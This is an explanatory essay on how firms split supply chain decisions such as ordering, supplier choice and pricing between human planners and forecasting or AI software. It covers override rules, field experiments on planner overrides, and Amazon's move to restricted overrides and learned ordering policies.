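# Dividing supply chain decisions between people and AI

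## How supply chain decisions are made and shared with software

A supply chain is the network of suppliers, factories, warehouses and carriers through which goods reach the people who buy them. Running one requires constant decisions about how much to buy, whom to buy from, where to store goods and what to do when a delivery fails. Software has helped with these decisions for decades, mostly by forecasting demand and calculating orders. Some newer systems learn ordering rules by trial and error in simulation. Others are AI agents, which are usually built on a language model and take actions such as placing orders.

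A system that divides supply chain decisions between people and software needs a rule about who has decision authority, the right to make a decision take effect. A program can calculate an order and leave a planner to release it, or it can send the order to the supplier itself. The calculation may be the same in both cases, but the two arrangements differ in who can stop or change the order and who has to explain it afterwards.

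Software already makes a large share of supply chain decisions at large firms. In *Future of Supply Chain*, Lara and Wassick (2023) describe how Amazon's forecasting models predict demand for every product, its buying systems set how much to purchase from suppliers, and its placement systems choose which of hundreds of warehouses will hold the goods. They add that nearly all advanced analytical methods in supply chains still rely on some human intervention or assistance.

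### Three kinds of decision

Firms usually sort supply chain decisions by time horizon, from strategic (where to build a warehouse) through tactical (how many trucks to schedule) to execution (which truck takes this parcel). Different teams traditionally handle each. Lara and Wassick point out that the closer a plan is to being carried out, the more information a team has and the less room it has to change the plan. For deciding what to hand to software, it is more useful to ask how often a decision comes up and how soon anyone can tell whether it was good.

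Inventory planning is the easiest of these decisions to automate and to study. A retailer may set order quantities for thousands of products every week, so it can compare the software's orders with its planners' orders many times. Each order is small, so one bad order does little harm, and within weeks the stock records show whether the shelves were empty or overfull. Much of this automation is simple. In *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement by researchers in operations management (the study of how firms make and move goods), Cohen, Dai, Perakis and colleagues (2026) call simple ordering rules "workhorses" in practice. They see the best case for learning methods where constraints are complex or conditions keep shifting.

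Firms choose suppliers less often, perhaps only once in several years for a given part. The results depend partly on the relationship that follows, since a supplier on good terms with a buyer may warn of a shortage early. These results are slow to show, and the firm never learns how the suppliers it turned down would have performed. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in medicine, where doctors often find out whether an algorithm was right about a tumour only if they do a biopsy. Much of the relevant information also reaches people before it reaches a database. Hosseini Dolatabad's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* gives the examples of rising political tension in a supplier's region and local labour trouble.

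Disruption response deals with events such as port closures and factory fires, which are rare and urgent and leave little data to learn from. According to Cohen and colleagues, automated forecasting, replenishment and routing work well in steady conditions but falter in unexpected disruptions, because models trained on past patterns can amplify errors when conditions move outside their data. They present this as a lesson of the COVID-19 pandemic but give no measured comparison to support it. The need for speed, however, is a reason to use AI. Cohen and colleagues mention Resilinc, a software company whose model predicts late purchase orders so that a firm can change carriers before the delay causes problems.

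The boundaries are not firm. A routine order becomes a disruption when the supplier fails to ship, and a person or a software system has to notice the change.

### One order, worked through

Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation of 20, so it sells between 80 and 120 in about two weeks out of three. Its stock must cover four weeks, including the wait for delivery and the time until the next order can arrive. A lost sale costs the shop $9, and holding an unsold unit costs $1.

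Demand over four weeks averages 400, with a standard deviation of 40. If the weeks are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number (20 × √4 = 40) rather than in proportion to it, because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out.

If the shop held exactly 400 units, it would run short about half the time. To see how far above 400 it should go, consider one more unit. When demand exceeds the stock, the extra unit saves a lost sale worth 9. When it does not, the unit sits on the shelf and costs 1. At 400 units the two outcomes are equally likely, so the next unit saves 4.50 on average and costs 0.50. At 440 units the chance of running short has dropped to about 16%, and the next unit still pays, though by less: it saves about 1.43 and costs about 0.84. The gain disappears when the probability that the stock covers demand reaches

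9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

Operations researchers call this number the critical fractile. If demand follows the usual bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie below the average plus 1.28 standard deviations, which gives

400 + 1.28 × 40 ≈ 451.

The base-stock level is a target for stock on hand plus stock on order. Each order brings the total up to that target. If the target is 451 units and 300 are on hand or on order, the software orders 151.

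People helped shape this result, since someone at the firm had to supply the 9 and the 1. The target would drop to 400 if a lost sale cost only 1, and rise to about 493 if it cost 99. As Hosseini Dolatabad puts it, algorithms optimise the objective that people give them. The answer is also a little less precise than it looks. Cohen and colleagues remark that the difference between forecasts of 63.5 and 65.3 units hardly matters when goods ship in cases of 24. With cases of that size, this shop would have to choose between 144 and 168 units.

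Suppose a colleague in marketing tells the planner that a promotion will run next week, and the planner expects it to add 80 sales. The promotion is private information, which means a person knows about it but it is not in the software's data. If the planner is right, average four-week demand rises to 480, the target rises to 531 and the order should be 231. If the order stays at 151, the chance of running short rises from 10% to about 77%.

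The planner's tip could still be wrong, because planners mishear things and marketing departments cancel promotions. Using the same cost figures, ordering 151 when the promotion is real costs the shop, on average, about 246 more than the best order would have, while ordering 231 for a promotion that never happens costs about 61 more. The planner's order therefore costs less on average than the other one if the planner's tips come true more than about one time in five. If the planner is unsure, an order somewhere in between would do better still. If storage cost more or a lost sale cost less, the tips would have to be right more often.

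Who should decide depends on how often planners' changes turn out to be right, which few firms could readily say. The planner could also avoid the choice between their own judgment and the software's by entering the promotion into the system and letting the software recalculate. This works well for a promotion with a start date and an expected rise in sales, but much less well for a supplier's offhand remark that the autumn might be difficult.

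### Four ways to share the order

A person overrides the software by changing or rejecting its recommendation or decision. Arrangements for sharing authority differ mainly in how easily a person can do this.

| Arrangement | Rule | What happens to the order for 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with free override | The software recommends, and a person may accept, change or ignore the recommendation. | The planner types 231 and releases the order. |
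| Restricted override | The recommendation stands unless a person justifies a change or gets approval for it. | The planner can order 231 after recording the promotion as the reason, or after a manager agrees. |
| Exception handling | The software acts alone within set limits and passes cases outside them to a person. | If the limit is 200 units, the software sends the order and the planner never sees it. |
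| Final authority | The software's decision takes effect, and no person may change it in the ordinary course. | The software sends the order. The planner may report the promotion, but the order stands. |

The exception limits in this example apply only to what is in the data, so they do not flag an order for 151 units that leaves out the promotion. If someone had entered the promotion, the software would have calculated an order for 231 units, found it above the limit and passed it to the planner, who would then have had little to add. A limit on order size catches typing errors and wild forecasts, but not missing information.

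Restricted override varies widely in strictness. A system that accepts any text as a reason barely differs from free override, while one that requires two signatures may discourage a planner from making a correct change. Recording the reasons also lets the firm check later which ones tended to prove correct.

Exception handling also depends on the handover, which is the transfer of a decision between software and a person, along with the information needed to make it. An alert that reads "order 231, limit exceeded" transfers the decision without most of that information.

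### Where these ideas come from

The question of what to leave to people is older than supply chain software, and the best-known early answer comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a report for the American air navigation authorities, compared people with the machines of the day. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were faster and stronger, and better at repetitive work, short-term storage, calculation and doing many things at once.

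The psychologists who wrote the list called it a starting point, though later readers often took it as a rule for assigning each task to whichever side does it better. The psychologists also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. That warning was justified at least for detecting statistical patterns, which Cohen and colleagues now name as a strength of machines. They leave understanding context and seeing a problem in a new way to people.

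Two other parts of the 1951 report have aged better than the list. One is the principle that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should make the decision, and close to where the information arises, as Fitts and colleagues wrote. In the shop, it is unclear who is best informed, because the software has the sales history and the planner knows about the promotion. A good arrangement would combine the two kinds of information and achieve complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

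The other is a warning that people who watch a machine for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and then don't know enough about the situation when they must suddenly take over. The psychologists preferred to have machines monitor people, for example by blocking an instruction that would put two aircraft in the same space. The equivalent in a warehouse would be software that prompts a planner to check the figure after typing 2,310 instead of 231. The report cited laboratory evidence on attention but listed the claim about monitoring as a hypothesis that needed testing in real workplaces.

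The 1951 report sketched four degrees of human participation, from full automation to human control with better instruments. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, described a finer scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the work. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it acts and reports only if asked. At the highest level, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Free override belongs in the lower half of this scale and final authority near the top. Exception handling has no fixed place on it because the level changes from one order to the next, depending on the limits. Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing a task, where person and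 computer work on it at the same time, from trading it, where one hands it over to the other. Exception handling is a form of trading, so the handover is especially important.

A single level of automation per system turned out to be too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and lets each stage have its own level. For the shop's order, software might count the stock and forecast demand without human involvement, propose 151 for the planner to approve, and then transmit the approved order automatically. "Automated ordering" could describe this system or one in which nobody approves anything. The paper also cautions that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it, so a designer has to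 consider what the remaining human job will be like.

Similar ladders have since appeared in supply chain work. In a talk, Boute (2021) described four stages for "control towers", the dashboards firms use to watch a whole supply network. Users first see events, then receive alerts, then make decisions using software recommendations, and finally agents run the network without human intervention. Cohen and colleagues, citing a 2021 article by Boute and Jan Van Mieghem, expect learning software to automate stable, repetitive replenishment and leave oversight, exceptions and strategic trade-offs to planners.

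A planner in control of an order decides about the 151 units before it goes out. Oversight in this sense means setting the costs and limits, watching results across thousands of orders and stepping in when they go wrong. This lets a planner cover far more products. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) found that automation was creating more and more similar jobs, with very high levels of responsibility and "very little to do". Planners in that position may also lose the skill they would need to take over an order from the software.

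A person who supervises or approves can rely on the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a planner approves 151 out of habit and remembers the promotion a week later. Algorithm aversion, which experimenters have studied at length, is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the person, often after the person has seen it err. A planner who watched the software miss one promotion might start to rewrite every order, including the many for which the planner has no promotion or other private information to add. People may also accept a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with trusting it. Hosseini Dolatabad notes that employees may follow an algorithm because that feels safer than challenging it.

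Whether it is safer depends on accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, which is separate from carrying the decision out. Suppose the shop sells out halfway through the promotion. Under advice with free override, a manager can ask the planner why the order was only 151. Under final authority, the planner could not change the order, so the manager has to find out who set the costs, who left the promotion calendar out of the data, or who gave the software final authority. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the hardest questions in practice are who answers when recommendations drift and how quickly the firm can detect and correct the drift.

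## What happens when planners and buyers override the software

Supply chain companies have long used software to forecast demand and let planners change the figures they disagree with. When a company keeps both the software's figures and the planners' changes, researchers can check which came closer to actual sales.

Most of this research measures forecast accuracy, but field experiments at an American car-parts retailer and at the online fashion retailer Zalando measured profit.

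### Planners' changes at four British companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, and the sales that followed. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes the companies, all based in Britain, as a subsidiary of an American drug maker, an international food company, a manufacturer of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. The manufacturers forecast a month ahead and the retailer a week ahead. Their software used fairly simple formulas to extend past sales into the future. Managers from sales, marketing, production and forecasting then met to review the figures and changed those that looked wrong, often because of a promotion, a price change or the weather.

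The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make every week and changed about 8%.

The researchers scored each forecast by its error, the gap between the forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, a planner raises the software's forecast from 600 units to 650, and the company then sells 580. The software's error is 20/580, or 3.4%, and the planner's is 70/580, or 12.1%. Because both forecasts exist for the same product in the same month, the comparison needs no control group. Its one flaw is that a forecast also affects how much stock there is to sell. A forecast that is too low can hold sales down and so look more accurate than it was.

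At the three manufacturers, planners' changes lowered the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, but the effect depended heavily on whether they raised or lowered the forecast. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). A "larger" change is one above the median size for its company and direction.

| Three manufacturers | Upward changes | Downward changes |
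|---|---|---|
| Mean error of the software's forecast | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean error after the planner's change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error of the software's forecast | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the planner's change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Smaller changes in the right direction | 55% | 63% |
| Larger changes in the right direction | 74% | 79% |

Planners who lowered a forecast cut the mean error by about 20 points, while those who raised one increased it by about 10. Upward changes slightly reduced the median error, which suggests that the typical increase helped a little, but a minority of very bad ones raised the mean. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism. They say planners overestimate what a promotion will do, partly because they share the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing, but are more realistic about bad news. The researchers found no evidence that planners had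 merely expected a promotion's effect too early.

The size of a change mattered too, and smaller upward changes went in the right direction only slightly more than half the time. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that planners make a large change only when they have good information about a coming event, because senior managers may notice if it goes wrong. Small changes are often hedges based on weak information, or a way for planners to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people at review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

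Forbidding small changes can make forecasts worse. The 2006 version of the study cancelled the smaller half of all changes in data set aside for testing, and the manufacturers' mean error rose for both upward and downward changes. Many of the small cuts had been in the right direction but should have been larger. A statistical correction that re-weighted each company's upward changes according to its past record worked better. It reduced their mean error from 42.5% to 32.9%, though the software alone would have had a mean error of 32.3%.

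Fildes and Goodwin calculate that banning upward changes would have increased the planners' contribution from 3.6 points to more than 20. The larger number seems to count only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, as the 3.6 is, the contribution would be about 9 points. That is still a large improvement, but Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend a ban, since planners sometimes have good reason to expect higher sales.

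The retailer looked much worse than the manufacturers. Its forecasters' upward changes doubled the mean error, from 32% to 65%, but they were often estimating how much stock to hold rather than expected sales. In the shop described earlier, expected demand over four weeks was 400 units and the stock target was 451. A planner who entered 451 as the forecast would look 13% too optimistic, but the shop would hold roughly the right amount of stock unless the ordering software added its own safety margin.

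Accuracy scores can therefore mislead, because they count a forecast that is 50 units too high the same as one that is 50 too low. In that shop, a lost sale cost so much more than an unsold unit that acting on tips about promotions could be profitable even if most of the tips were false. A company could make money by raising its forecasts even if that made them less accurate.

The software at these companies was also weak. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's gave better forecasts than either the software or the planners. Some of the planners' changes may have corrected for bad formulas, and better software would need fewer corrections.

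### The same test with machine-learning forecasts

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines how planners changed a machine-learning system's forecasts at a large European retailer. It covers 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. As in earlier research, large increases were common and often wrong, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate.

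*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the German university KLU, where two of the three researchers worked, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that half of the changes helped. The chance that a change would improve the forecast rose above 70% when planners had information the system lacked, such as news of a local event or a competitor's actions. But planners tended to correct for weather or discounts that the system had already taken into account. Planners at the four British companies could usually assume that their software had no information about a promotion, whereas planners using a machine-learning system have to know what is in its data before they can tell whether their own information is new to it.

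That figure gives some support to the idea that people should step in when they have private information. Evidence that they do so in practice is weaker. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes improved accuracy for only just over half of products. It found little sign that planners made good use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

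McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system, and also ran two laboratory experiments. Planners made smaller changes as the forecasts improved, but they reacted more strongly to errors from a system labelled "AI" than to errors from a traditional model. A company could therefore install a better system and, after a few visible mistakes, get larger overrides than before. The summary of the research gives no figures on whether the planners' changes helped.

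Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to bring in a person. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied forecasts for about 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company sold through a large Chinese online retailer. They compared forecasts made by software alone with forecasts in which people took part at the main steps or at every step. People helped most when the forecast looked far ahead and demand was fairly predictable, and least when it looked a short way ahead and demand was erratic. One possible explanation is that planners may know about next season's plans but not what will cause a sudden jump in sales this week. The researchers compared products with similar turnover, price and category, so the result depends on how alike those products really were.

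### A car-parts retailer that ignored some of its buyers' overrides

To measure the financial value of overrides, a company has to ignore some of them and observe the results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a year-long experiment with an American retailer of replacement car parts that did this.

A car owner who needs a part won't wait for it, so a store that doesn't have it loses the sale. But a single car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and no store can stock them all. One car parts retailer sold through its stock only about once a year, so it built a tool that recommended underperforming products to remove from each store, based on local car registrations, weather and each product's sales history. The company's buyers, who decided what the stores would carry,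 rejected more than half of the recommendations.

The retailer wanted to know whether buyers overrode the tool out of pride or because they knew something its data did not include. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, it honoured the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, removing flagged products even if the buyer wanted to keep them. The random choice of stores matters because buyers do not reject recommendations at random. If they tend to keep products that are about to recover, they will look good whether or not another product would have made better use of the shelf.

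The stores that honoured the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than the stores that followed the algorithm, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account of the experiment from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer. But for growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market, the overrides increased profitability by more than 23%. Kesavan and Kushwaha also report in their abstract that buyers did better than the tool on growth-stage products and worse on mature and declining ones. The overrides reduced profitability overall because the great majority of the parts were mature or declining.

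The 5.77% is relative to the profitability of the stores that followed the algorithm. The 23% appears to use the same baseline, but only for growth-stage products. The university does not specify whether profitability covers everything in a store or only the products the tool had flagged, so neither figure converts directly into a share of the retailer's total profit.

An invented example shows how much the average can hide. Suppose the algorithm alone would earn the retailer $100, with $10 from growth-stage products and $90 from older ones. Honouring every override raises the $10 to $12.30 but lowers the total to $94.23, because the older products earn only $81.93, about 9% less. If the retailer honoured overrides only for growth-stage products, it would earn $102.30. A manager who knew only that overrides lowered the total by 5.77% would stop buyers from overriding the algorithm at all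 and give up the extra $2.30.

Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the buyers' success with new products to information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. An independent retailer therefore has no useful sales history for its algorithm to learn from. But the manufacturers also supply the retailer and can already see which parts are selling, so the retailer's buyers can ask them. The researchers learned from interviews that buyers and suppliers have such conversations all the time.

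This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, because the retailer randomised whether an override counted, not whether a buyer had talked to a supplier. Another possible explanation is that the algorithm was too quick to drop products with little sales history. Every override in this trial kept a product on the shelf, so a rule that protected all new products might have produced part of the 23% without buyers' help. Testing this would require a third group of stores that kept every new product automatically.

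The experiment also covers only one company and one kind of decision, in a trade where goods sell slowly and at high margins. A buyer's mistake about a brake part may take a year to show, while a grocer would notice a mistake within days. Newer software might also reduce the buyers' advantage by estimating demand for a new part from similar older ones or by using sales data from the manufacturers.

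### Price overrides at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments at Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. Every week, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can override this with a deeper discount, but they apply the same one in every country. The first trial covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' overrides that Zalando's forecasts ranked lowest for profit margin. Zalando blocked these overrides for a randomly chosen group of products. Prices in that group rose by 30%, revenue fell by 60% and profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is probably so large because the discounted products had been earning very little.

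The second trial, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group. It had no significant effect on profit. When the researchers divided the overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but this time the gain was not statistically significant. Both trials were short for a fashion business. Blocking discounts left more clothes unsold, and any later markdowns on them fell outside the measurement period.

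### Matching authority to private information

Together, the two sets of experiments support limiting when people can override the software. A company could allow overrides only in the kinds of decision where people regularly have information the software lacks. This is close to the principle in the 1951 air traffic report that the best-informed person should decide, except that the software may now have the better information.

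At the car-parts retailer, such a rule would give buyers the final decision on new products and the tool the final decision on the rest. The university's account suggests another division, in which buyers choose which products to carry and the algorithm distributes them among the stores. This would use what buyers know about a product's prospects without asking them to judge its chances in hundreds of places. It would also leave them more time to talk to suppliers, who provide their information.

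The retailer's experiment compared honouring all overrides with ignoring them all, so it did not test either arrangement. The case for a split comes from looking at different products afterwards. Zalando's first trial was closer to a direct test because it blocked only the overrides that the company expected to do badly. Profit rose. In the second trial, the gain from blocking the worse half of overrides was no longer clear, which weakens the first result somewhat.

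A company also cannot see private information directly, so it needs a proxy it can measure. The car-parts result suggests using the product's age, and Zalando's researchers used predicted profit margin. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, divides authority by how fast products sell.

A stand-in that works at one company may fail at another. Stidsen, writing for the supply chain software vendor e2open, reports that planners' changes made forecasts considerably worse for new products and improved them by 6% for products that were being phased out. This is nearly the reverse of the car-parts result. The figures are the vendor's own and measure accuracy rather than profit, but the difference has a sensible explanation, since customers often tell planners about the last orders they mean to place before a product disappears. In both cases people did best where someone outside the company had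 told them something useful, but this happened at opposite ends of a product's life.

To find out where its own planners have this advantage, a company needs to record why they make changes and then check the results. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, mostly American, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Three of the four forecasting systems had a notes feature, but planners used it so erratically that they could not use the notes to explain their own past changes.

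Sometimes it is better to give the software the information people have than to let them override it, as when a planner enters a promotion into the system. The car-parts retailer might likewise get early sales figures from its suppliers and feed them to the software. If that worked, the buyers would lose much of their advantage with new products, and there would be less reason to let them override it. But suppliers might not share frank opinions in informal conversation if those opinions went into a database.

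People may also change how they work once they know that software will filter their decisions. The 2006 version of the four-company study warned that planners whose figures are corrected automatically may put less effort into them, or distort them to cancel out the correction. The category managers in Zalando's first trial did not know about the experiment and proposed discounts as usual. If they learned that a filter was discarding half of those discounts, they might propose fewer and choose them better, or stop paying attention to the trends that made some of their overrides worth keeping.

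## Amazon moves from optional advice to restricted overrides

Zalando and the car-parts retailer blocked overrides for a limited time as an experiment. Amazon restricted them for years across its retail business, under a programme known as "Hands off the Wheel". Accounts of the programme come from journalists and from current and former employees. They describe how the override rules changed, but nobody has published a controlled comparison that would measure the effect of the change. Amazon's researchers have published trials of its ordering software, but these compare one piece of software with another.

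### From advice to targets

Amazon used to rely on "vendor managers" to buy goods from suppliers. The vendor manager for Tide detergent, for example, worked out how much each warehouse needed and when, negotiated the price and placed the orders. In 2012 senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work, according to *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt in TheWrap from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Employees called the effort Project Yoda.

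Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, led a team that ranged from a few dozen scientists to more than 100. Amazon had 20 million products to forecast. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products but failed on those that customers bought only occasionally. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with the actual figures from Amazon's staff.

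When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon put them into the vendor managers' ordering tools as advice that managers could freely override. If a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing campaign, a manager could increase the order. That example comes from *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times based largely on interviews with current and former employees.

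In 2015 the project became Hands off the Wheel, and senior leaders soon set high targets for the share of retail employees' actions that the system should handle alone. Under this system of restricted overrides, managers had to justify an override, and some overrides needed approval from a category manager, the executive in charge of a group of products. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that staff gradually lost the freedom to decide what to buy, even before big holidays.

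Around 2016 Amazon also stopped having vendor managers negotiate "lightning deals", the short sales that move a lot of stock before occasions such as Mother's Day. Suppliers instead used a portal that determined whether Amazon wanted the deal and how many units it would buy. The portal left no room for bargaining, unlike the negotiation chatbots some firms now use. It also removed a reason for suppliers and vendor managers to talk. If Amazon's managers got tips in those conversations, as the car-parts buyers apparently did, the portal would have left them with less private information and so fewer good reasons to override.

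### Accuracy, cost and the targets

The employees who spoke to Bloomberg said Amazon increasingly discouraged overrides as the software proved accurate. Kwon agreed that it was "a better model" than manual ordering, but neither she nor Herbrich gave error rates. Even if the software is more accurate on average, people may still do better on some products, as the car-parts buyers did on new ones.

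Requiring managers to justify overrides could in principle let through those based on private information, such as news of a marketing campaign, while screening out those based on a vague hunch. But the automation targets worked against this, because a good override lowers the share of automated actions just as much as a bad one. According to the Los Angeles Times, the push to automate made managers reluctant to override at all. A target based on how overrides turned out would not have had this problem.

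Cost was another motive. In a second book excerpt in TheWrap, Herbrich says that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles between 10,000 and 100,000. At 300 products each, Amazon would need about 67,000 vendor managers to handle 20 million products. An Amazon spokesperson said that Herbrich's numbers were only an example and not to be taken at face value. Even so, Amazon could not have people review every order, however good their judgment was.

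Amazon's story lacks a comparison of override rules, but a Chinese vending machine company has since run one. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules for restocking machines. Some could not override the algorithm, some could override it freely, and some could reduce its quantities for at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. The limit cut stock by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers chose better products to override.

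The gains were largest for experienced workers and, as at the car-parts retailer, for growth-stage products. This supports restricting overrides without abolishing them. It does not show that Amazon's version worked, because the vending company limited the number of overrides and did not require justification or approval. A worker limited to two changes has to pick the best two, while a manager who must write an explanation may decide that no change is worth the effort.

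### Can software learn from orders that people changed?

Another argument for restricting overrides is that a system cannot learn from its own decisions if it never makes any. The accounts of Hands off the Wheel do not attribute this argument to Amazon's leaders. The closest claim comes from internal documents about software that assigns warehouse workers to jobs. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which relays a 2026 Business Insider investigation, quotes one document's claim that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its decisions.

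For ordering, the argument is mostly wrong. In the shop described earlier, the software's order would have brought the total to 451 units, and the planner's larger order brought it to 531. Suppose customers then want 470 units. The shop sells all 470 and has 61 left, which costs it $61. It can also calculate that under the software's order it would have missed 19 sales at $9 each, a loss of $171. The software can therefore learn from this order even though the planner rejected its recommendation.

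A cut is harder to learn from. Suppose the planner orders only 51 units, for a total of 351, and the shop sells out. The sales record shows that customers wanted at least 351 units, but not how many more they would have bought. If they wanted exactly 351, the cut saved the shop $100 in unsold stock. If they wanted 451, it cost the shop $900 in lost sales.

An online retailer can partly fill this gap because it records page views for products that are out of stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's researchers calculate the fraction of page views that lead to a purchase when a product is available, then apply it to the views the product gets while out of stock. If one view in ten normally leads to a sale and the product had 400 views after it sold out, the estimate is 40 missed sales. The shop's demand would then be 391, and the planner's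 cut would have cost about $300 more than following the software. The estimate could be too high if the same customers kept returning to see whether the product was back.

Giving the software full control would not solve the problem of hidden demand. Software that orders too little also sells out, and if it treats the low sales as low demand, it will order even less next time. Madeka and colleagues note that researchers who study airline and hotel pricing have described a similar "spiral down". A person who occasionally increases an order could break the spiral by showing that customers wanted more.

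Madeka and colleagues also prove how well a retailer can judge ordering rules from past data. Suppose it tests K rules by replaying each one on the histories of N products over T weeks. If the histories are complete and independent of each other, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's average result in the replay is within

R × T × √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

of its true average. R is the difference between the best and worst possible result for one product in one week. With a hundred times as many products, the possible error is ten times smaller. Testing more rules matters much less: at δ = 5%, going from 10 rules to 1,000 increases the possible error by only a third. It makes no difference to the formula whether a person or a program placed the original orders.

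When the retailer has to estimate missing data, the possible error grows by R × T × ε, where ε measures how far off the estimates are. Adding more products does not reduce this term. The assumption that products are independent is also optimistic, since a pandemic or a recession changes demand for thousands of them at once.

The proof depends most on the assumption that orders do not affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times. This assumption fails if a manager who has bought too much of a product then promotes it, because the data will seem to show that large orders were justified. It also fails if suppliers give discounts on large orders or take longer to fill them. Past data provide little evidence of how a supplier would respond to an order much larger than any Amazon had placed, and no direct evidence of delivery times in weeks when nobody ordered. Amazon's simulation also assumed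 that suppliers always delivered in full. Madeka and colleagues warn that such gaps could cancel out a rule's apparent advantage, and they recommend constantly checking the simulation against reality.

To check it, a company has to let the software place some real orders. The company can do this for a random sample of products over a few months and leave managers free to override the rest. The need to learn is therefore a good argument for trials, but a weak one for discouraging overrides everywhere.

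### Trials of Amazon's ordering software

Amazon's researchers ran such a trial. They had trained a neural network to choose order quantities directly from information such as past sales, page views, prices and current stock. Stock equals the previous stock plus deliveries minus sales, so a computer can calculate how a small change in the network's ordering rule would have changed total earnings, and adjust the rule accordingly. The network learned from 104 weeks of data on 80,000 products.

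In a simulation of 19 later weeks, the researchers gave a score of 100 to an imaginary buyer who knew the future. The network scored 79. The standard "newsvendor" method, which resembles the calculation behind the shop's target of 451, scored 65. A simple adjustment for delivery times raised that score to 74, so nearly two thirds of the network's gain over the standard method did not require a neural network.

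In the real trial, the researchers randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the network or Amazon's existing newsvendor system for 26 weeks. The network reduced stock by about 12%, plus or minus 6 points, with no significant change in revenue. Because the control group also used software, the trial did not test whether the network would outperform a vendor manager, or whether a vendor manager could improve on the network.

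*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three further trials of the same method at "a large e-retailer", each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. In the first, stock fell by 15.2% with no clear change in "reward", which in the earlier work meant sales revenue minus purchasing costs. The other two tested a version trained with a different model of how deliveries arrive. Reward rose by 3.5% and 2.7% in these trials, even though stock also rose, by 11.1% and 3.3%.

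The researchers also used the first trial to check their simulations in a way that past data alone would not have allowed. The newer simulator had predicted the change in stock to within its margin of error.

### What vendor managers did instead

Herbrich told Kantrowitz that vendor managers now change the software's inputs instead of its outputs. When an order looks wrong, they try to find out which data caused the problem.

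Amazon's system was making poor forecasts for some basic clothes, and Herbrich could not see why something as predictable as white socks should be hard to forecast. He ordered a review of the data and found 58,000 colour categories, many created by misspellings and unusual spellings. The forecasts recovered once Amazon standardised the colours.

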